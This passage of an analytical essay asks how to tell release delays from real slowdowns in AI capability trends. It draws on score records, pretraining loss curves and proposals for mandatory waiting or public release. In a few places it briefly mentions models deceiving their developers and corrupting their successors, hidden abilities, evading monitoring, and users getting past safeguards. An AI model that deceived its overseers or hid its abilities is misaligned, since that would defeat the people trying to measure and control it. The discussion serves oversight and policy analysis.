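The table sorts three flat stretches by cause. The middle row covers only OpenAI's GPT models, because the record across all models rose three times during that stretch.

| Flat stretch | Length | Release timing | One company's head start | Slower pretraining | Cannot be determined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus | 352 days | None documented | About 180 days | Probably much of the other 170 days | Whether OpenAI had a better model in 2023 |
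| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | 290 days | At least 110 days | None | The small step, more than the wait | Cause of the other 180 days |
| o1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 days | Up to 101 days | None | Little or none | How far o3 changed before release |

The 110 days run from the first report that employees had tested Orion to its public release. Some of that time may have gone into further training rather than waiting. The 101 days run from o3's announcement, which is the right starting point only if the December version was already clearly better than o1, as its test results suggest.

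Releasing o3 in December would have moved the flat stretch without removing it. If the December version had scored as high as the April version, the record would have risen to 147.1 three days after o1's release and stayed there for 172 days, until o3-pro beat it by half a point in June 2025. That gap would have been longer than the one that actually occurred.

As a separate test, the table compares how much the ECI record rose in the year before and the year after each claim. It also includes Newport's question, after GPT-5, about whether AI might not get much better for a while. The dividing dates are the end of June for Lovely and 13 August for Newport.

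| Claim or question | Gain in the year before | Gain in the year after |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, May 2024 | 2.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Lovely, June 2024 | 3.8 points | 17.5 points |
| The Information, 9 November 2024 | 10.5 points | 13.7 points |
| Sparks, 26 November 2024 | 10.5 points | 16.4 points |
| Newport, August 2025 | 20.0 points | 12.5 points |

Marcus and Lovely wrote after a year of very slow progress in public scores, while the other three wrote after years of fast progress. Only Newport's question was followed by a slower year, and even then scores rose 12.5 points, close to the trend of 14.

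Reasoning models account for much of the later gain in each of the four rows from 2024, so the four claims did not fail independently. If reasoning models had not worked, the pessimists might have looked right for another year or more. The Information also claimed less than the writers who repeated its report. It described slower improvement in the GPT models themselves, and OpenAI's pretraining did not speed up until fifteen months later.

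## How can a release gap be told apart from a real slowdown?

AI companies often have a better model than any they have released, since their employees usually get the next model before the public does. A flat stretch in public scores can therefore reflect a release gap rather than a slowdown. But someone who gives this explanation after six months, a year and two years, without ever naming a result that would change their mind, could go on believing in steady progress even if all research had stopped.

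If the apparent stall is only a release gap and research has continued out of public view at the old pace, the next major release should land near the old trend line. A release well below that line would be evidence against the release-gap explanation.

### The catch-up test

Suppose a company raises the ECI record to 160 on 1 January, exactly on a trend of 14 points a year, and nobody beats it until the company's next release on 1 October. The release lag is two months both times, so the company finished the first model on 1 November and the second on 1 August. On 1 January its internal frontier was already at 162.3. The October score depends on what its researchers achieved between January and August.

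| Research from 1 January | Expected score on 1 October | Points below the trend line |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at 14 points a year | 170.5 | 0 |
| Slows to 7 points a year | 166.4 | 4.1 |
| Stops | 162.3 | 8.2 |

Real scores will differ somewhat from these predictions because of measurement error and ordinary differences between models. If these together have a standard deviation of 3 points, a score of 170 is about 26 times as likely with continued research as with a complete stop, while a score of 164 is about 9 times as likely with a complete stop. Someone who was 80% sure that research had continued, and saw a complete stop as the only alternative, should be only 31% sure after seeing a score of 164. That score would barely help distinguish a complete stop from a slowdown to half the pace.

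Because 164 is 6.5 points below the line, a defender of steady progress who blamed a longer lag would need 5.6 extra months, or 7.6 months in total. That is about twice the 117 days the public waited for o3, the longest wait whose start and end dates are both firm. Anyone who explains a shortfall by unreleased progress should therefore say before the release how long a lag they would accept. They should also say which model will count, because a company can give a disappointing flagship a more modest name, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-4.5.

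The test works only for long gaps. ECI records have come every 53 days on average since o1-mini. If companies release models two months after finishing them, research could stop completely on the day of one record without affecting the next, because the next model would already be finished. After a complete stop, the shortfall would take about seven months to reach 6 points, or two standard deviations.

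After GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, the record rose by only 0.3 points in 103 days. It had risen at 14.9 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5, and extending that line gives 155.1 for 11 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro that day, and it scores exactly 155.1 in Epoch AI's data, with a 90% range from 153.0 to 157.2. If all research had stopped when GPT-5 came out, a two-month lag between development and release would have allowed a score of at most 152.4, which is below that range. If research had slowed to half its pace, the score could have reached 153.8, which is inside it. The release was therefore good evidence against a complete stop but not against a moderate slowdown, and the exact match with the line was partly luck.

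The catch-up test is better at detecting a lasting slowdown than at ruling out a temporary one, because a release on the trend line doesn't prove that research was steady during the gap. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that companies can build up an "overhang" of unused ideas or computing power while a limit holds them back. Once the limit ends, a company could very quickly return close to its original trend. An accidental delay could end the same way. gw reads OpenAI's pretraining in 2026 as an example, with two years of research put to use in a few months.

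### Checking dates, companies and open models

While a gap is still open, it can also help to plot each model at the date when employees first used it, which removes the release lag from the chart. But companies rarely publish that date, and using it only for the newest models creates a false acceleration. The date of the first announcement is available more often. For xAI's Grok-3 mini, Epoch AI lists a publication date 49 days before the release of the version it scored. However, an announced model may have no score to plot. Epoch's data lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as published in May 2026 and unreleased, with no ECI score.

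Which version of a model the date should refer to can also be unclear, because companies save several versions, called checkpoints, during training. Two unreleased Anthropic models on METR's chart share their dates with public ones, and dprkay infers that they are different checkpoints of the same pretrained models. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. An analyst who combined the date of an early checkpoint with the score of a later one could place the internal frontier too high.

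Following each company separately also helps, because the overall record often reflects only one company. OpenAI made 13 of the 18 models that set an ECI record from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. A slow period at OpenAI can stall the overall record unless a competitor is close behind. Anthropic has since taken over OpenAI's position at the frontier, according to nostalgebraist.

If a flat stretch comes from one company's schedule, companies with different schedules should keep improving through it. They did in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI made no progress on the ECI between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while Claude Opus gained 5.2 points in 111 days and Gemini Pro gained 6.7 points in 154 days. A shared obstacle, such as a shortage of training data, would probably have slowed all three companies. But the Claude and Gemini models started below GPT-5, which weakens this evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 only reached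 GPT-5's level, and Gemini Pro finished only about 3 points above it.

Several companies can also stop releasing models at the same time for reasons unrelated to research. In June 2026, for example, the US government restricted access to new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. A period without visible progress across companies is better evidence of a slowdown when no such event has occurred.

The main drawback of following one company is having fewer models to plot. If a company releases five models at equal intervals over a year and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the fitted pace can easily be wrong by 5 points a year in either direction. With three models over six months, it can be wrong by 11 points a year, so a true pace of 14 points a year could look like 3 or 25.

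Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, offer another comparison. Most of the strongest come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, which set their own release schedules. In the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 ECI points behind the best closed ones. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months, so the gap looks larger in points than in time. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) estimated the gap at about three months, using scores from Artificial Analysis.

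Ivanov estimates that the best open-weight reasoning models improve by 13.3 points a year. At that pace, they would close an 8-point gap in about seven months if the closed models' record stopped rising. If they then went well past that record, this would show that the field had not reached a limit. The flat closed record would need another explanation, such as the closed companies' release decisions or problems of their own.

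Open-weight models are not fully independent of closed ones, however, because their developers can train them on a closed model's answers, a method called distillation. This gives the open-weight model some of the closed model's ability without its developer having to work out how to produce it. Distillation works best when the closed model is stronger and publicly available.

Suppose closed companies stop releasing models in January but continue their research, and open-weight developers rely heavily on distillation with a four-month delay. Open-weight scores keep rising until about May, then level off because developers have no stronger public model to distill. By summer, both kinds of model look stalled, and an observer might conclude that the whole field has hit a limit, even though the pause in releases caused both plateaus. An open-weight stall below the best public closed models is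 therefore weaker evidence about the field's underlying pace than open-weight progress beyond them.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

All of these checks depend on someone releasing or announcing a model. Companies also have measurements that don't depend on either, and in November 2026 OpenAI published one of the most useful, its pretraining loss. A company can measure this as soon as the main training run ends, before the model is ready for users. Kaplan notes that companies can use it to forecast how strong the model will be.

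According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. Cotra and Denain found a sevenfold acceleration, to a pace of 0.156 a year. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports an acceleration of four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend.

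The measurements don't depend on releases, but METR's chart does, because it plots each model at its release date. A change in the delay between finishing a model and releasing it could therefore distort this trend too. Such a distortion couldn't plausibly explain a sevenfold change, but it adds to the uncertainty about when the trend changed. METR left OpenAI's unreleased model out when fitting the trend.

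That model's loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, gives a rough idea of OpenAI's lead in pretraining. At a rate of 0.156 a year, the difference equals about 68 days of progress. If the pace is four to ten times the old one instead of seven, the lead is between about seven weeks and four months. The 68-day estimate is close to the two months estimated for Anthropic's average lead, although the Anthropic estimate concerns overall capability.

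Loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, so a flat loss alone does not show that progress has stalled. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists three successive Claude Sonnet models with nearly equal losses but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140.

Ivanov's work on open-weight models shows roughly how much progress the loss doesn't measure. Across 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, with a 95% range from 4.8 to 9.0. Some of that gain may have come from distillation, which the calculation doesn't separate from the developers' own research.

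The opposite disagreement arose in 2026, when OpenAI's loss started falling much faster but neither the ECI nor METR's capability index changed pace. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers suggested an explanation on 5 December. Models also differ in how well they use additional output, for example when they reason at length before answering, and the indexes reflect this skill while the loss does not. OpenAI's earlier gains may have come more from better reasoning and its recent ones more from better pretraining, so overall capability could have risen steadily even though the loss began falling faster. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of publication that is less thoroughly reviewed.

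Some of the sharp change could also be an artefact. OpenAI used a small sample of its own code, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the researcher Toby Ord was concerned that this kind of problem had produced the shape of the curve. Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, which would make them better at predicting code in particular. Ivanov's results barely changed when he measured the loss on web text instead of code, which suggests that the extra code matters little for open-weight models. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs.

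Anthropic's loss curve, published on 4 December, can be partly compared with OpenAI's. It runs from the first Claude model to the company's latest internal ones, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Each company tests on its own data, so outsiders can compare the slopes but not the levels. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had not levelled off as much. The shared speed-up makes it less likely that OpenAI's pattern is pure chance, but the weaker change at Anthropic suggests that some of OpenAI's sevenfold change was recovery from its own slow years.

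### Success on internal research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed, without help, research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Because this rate reflects the agents' work in each month, it can rise when employees get a better model, even if the public doesn't get one.

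The average covers very different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at about 75% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The average could therefore change just because researchers gave agents a different mix of tasks.

That mix is likely to become harder as agents improve, which can hide progress. Suppose researchers first give agents 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, and the agents complete 50% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Later, they give them 40 easy tasks and 60 hard ones, and the agents complete 70% and 25%. The overall success rate rises only from 42% to 43%, although the agents have become much better at both kinds. OpenAI said in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks, so the rise to 46% may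 understate their improvement. Giving agents the same set of tasks every month would avoid this problem.

Better tools and more computing time could also have raised the rate without a better model. And a doubled success rate doesn't mean that research moves twice as fast. In its September post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI warned that research has many potential bottlenecks and that the overall pace of research probably won't keep up with measures like these.

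### What companies choose to publish

Both measures have the same weakness as release dates, because the company decides what outsiders see and when. OpenAI published its losses about nine months after they began falling faster. It published no such record in the preceding years, when the curve would have looked much less impressive, so outsiders couldn't have used the measure to check the stall claims of 2024. There is no evidence that OpenAI waited for a good moment to publish.

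Pachocki acknowledges that the data helps competitors gauge OpenAI's progress, but argues that shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify publishing it. Pachocki also proposes that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in reply, partly to argue that limits on loss alone would not work. Each company released its data in support of a policy argument, and no neutral agency decides what goes into either series.

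A company could also distort a loss series if a limit depended on it. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its loss on such text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A subtler version could make a company's progress look slower than it is. Larsen and colleagues think outside auditors would need to read the training algorithms and datasets, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

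### Would mandatory waiting or public release help?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation that would make companies wait before using a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel says the wait could be 60 to 90 days at first and much longer later. This would slow the use of AI to build better AI, but a company could keep its new model private the whole time. The best public models could still go long periods without improving, and outsiders would still have to guess what the company had.

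Patel would also require the model to be available to the public during the wait, so no company could use a model to build its successor until it had been public for at least 90 days. Companies could finish their safety work before the release, and the public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research.

Patel's rule would have kept models of Claude Mythos Preview's class out of Anthropic's AI research until 7 September 2026, 90 days after the release of Claude Fable 5 and 195 days after employees began using Mythos Preview widely. If the 90-day count had paused while the US government kept Fable 5 offline, the wait would have been more than two weeks longer. Anthropic would probably have tried to release the model sooner, which is part of the rule's purpose.

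Such a rule would also make flat stretches easier to interpret. If the public had received no new model for a year, companies that followed the rule would not have used a newer one to speed up their research either. They could still have trained better models with the help of old ones, but one common reason to expect fast hidden progress would no longer apply.

The main objection is that releasing a model can be dangerous, because some users will keep trying prompts until they get past its safeguards. A very capable model might then help them build a biological weapon or attack computer systems. Patel replies that a company which can't trust its model and monitoring with the public should trust them even less with building the next generation of AI. Patel thinks the problems a company must solve to release a model safely are a subset of those it must solve to use the model safely in research.

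This reply is strong when the danger comes from the model's own aims, since a model that deceives its developers could corrupt its successors, but it is weaker when the danger comes from users. A company can choose and supervise a few thousand employees, but not hundreds of millions of customers. A model could be reasonably safe for the company's own researchers to use and still give dangerous help to a determined attacker outside the company.

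*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post written in June while Fable 5 was unavailable, makes a similar case to Patel's but concedes more to the objection. It accepts that delaying a dangerous model probably reduces misuse in the short term, but considers the effect over one to five years unclear. It also warns that competitors can use a public model for their own AI research or distil it, which speeds up the whole field and reduces the leader's advantage. The post considers this plausibly the largest downside of public release, but still guesses that the benefits are greater, because outsiders can study the models and prepare for them.

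According to the same post, some existing laws make the gap between internal and public models more likely to grow. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a transparency report before they release a frontier model, and the EU's AI Act sets conditions for putting the most powerful models on the European market. These rules can delay a release without delaying the company's own use of the model.

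Instead of releasing their internal models, companies could report what those models can do. According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. OpenAI's November report also includes the company's own version of the ECI. Reports like these would give outsiders much of the information they need about the pace of research, without giving attackers the model.

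A fixed reporting schedule would matter as much as the choice of measures. At Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 AECI points a year, a quarterly report on the best internal model would be 3.6 points out of date on average and a monthly report 1.2 points, plus any progress made while the report was being prepared. By comparison, Anthropic's internal models have been about 5 points ahead of its public ones on average. Regular reports would also stop a company from publishing only after good months, and a missing report would be informative.

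Outsiders would still have to trust the company's measurements unless the company gave an independent tester access to its models. Even an independent assessment can be limited. When METR assessed Anthropic, it did not test the unreleased models and could not publish most of its important evidence. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for measuring every company's loss. If that third party used the dataset to test each company's best model and published the results on fixed dates, companies could keep their models private without controlling when the public learned about progress in pretraining.
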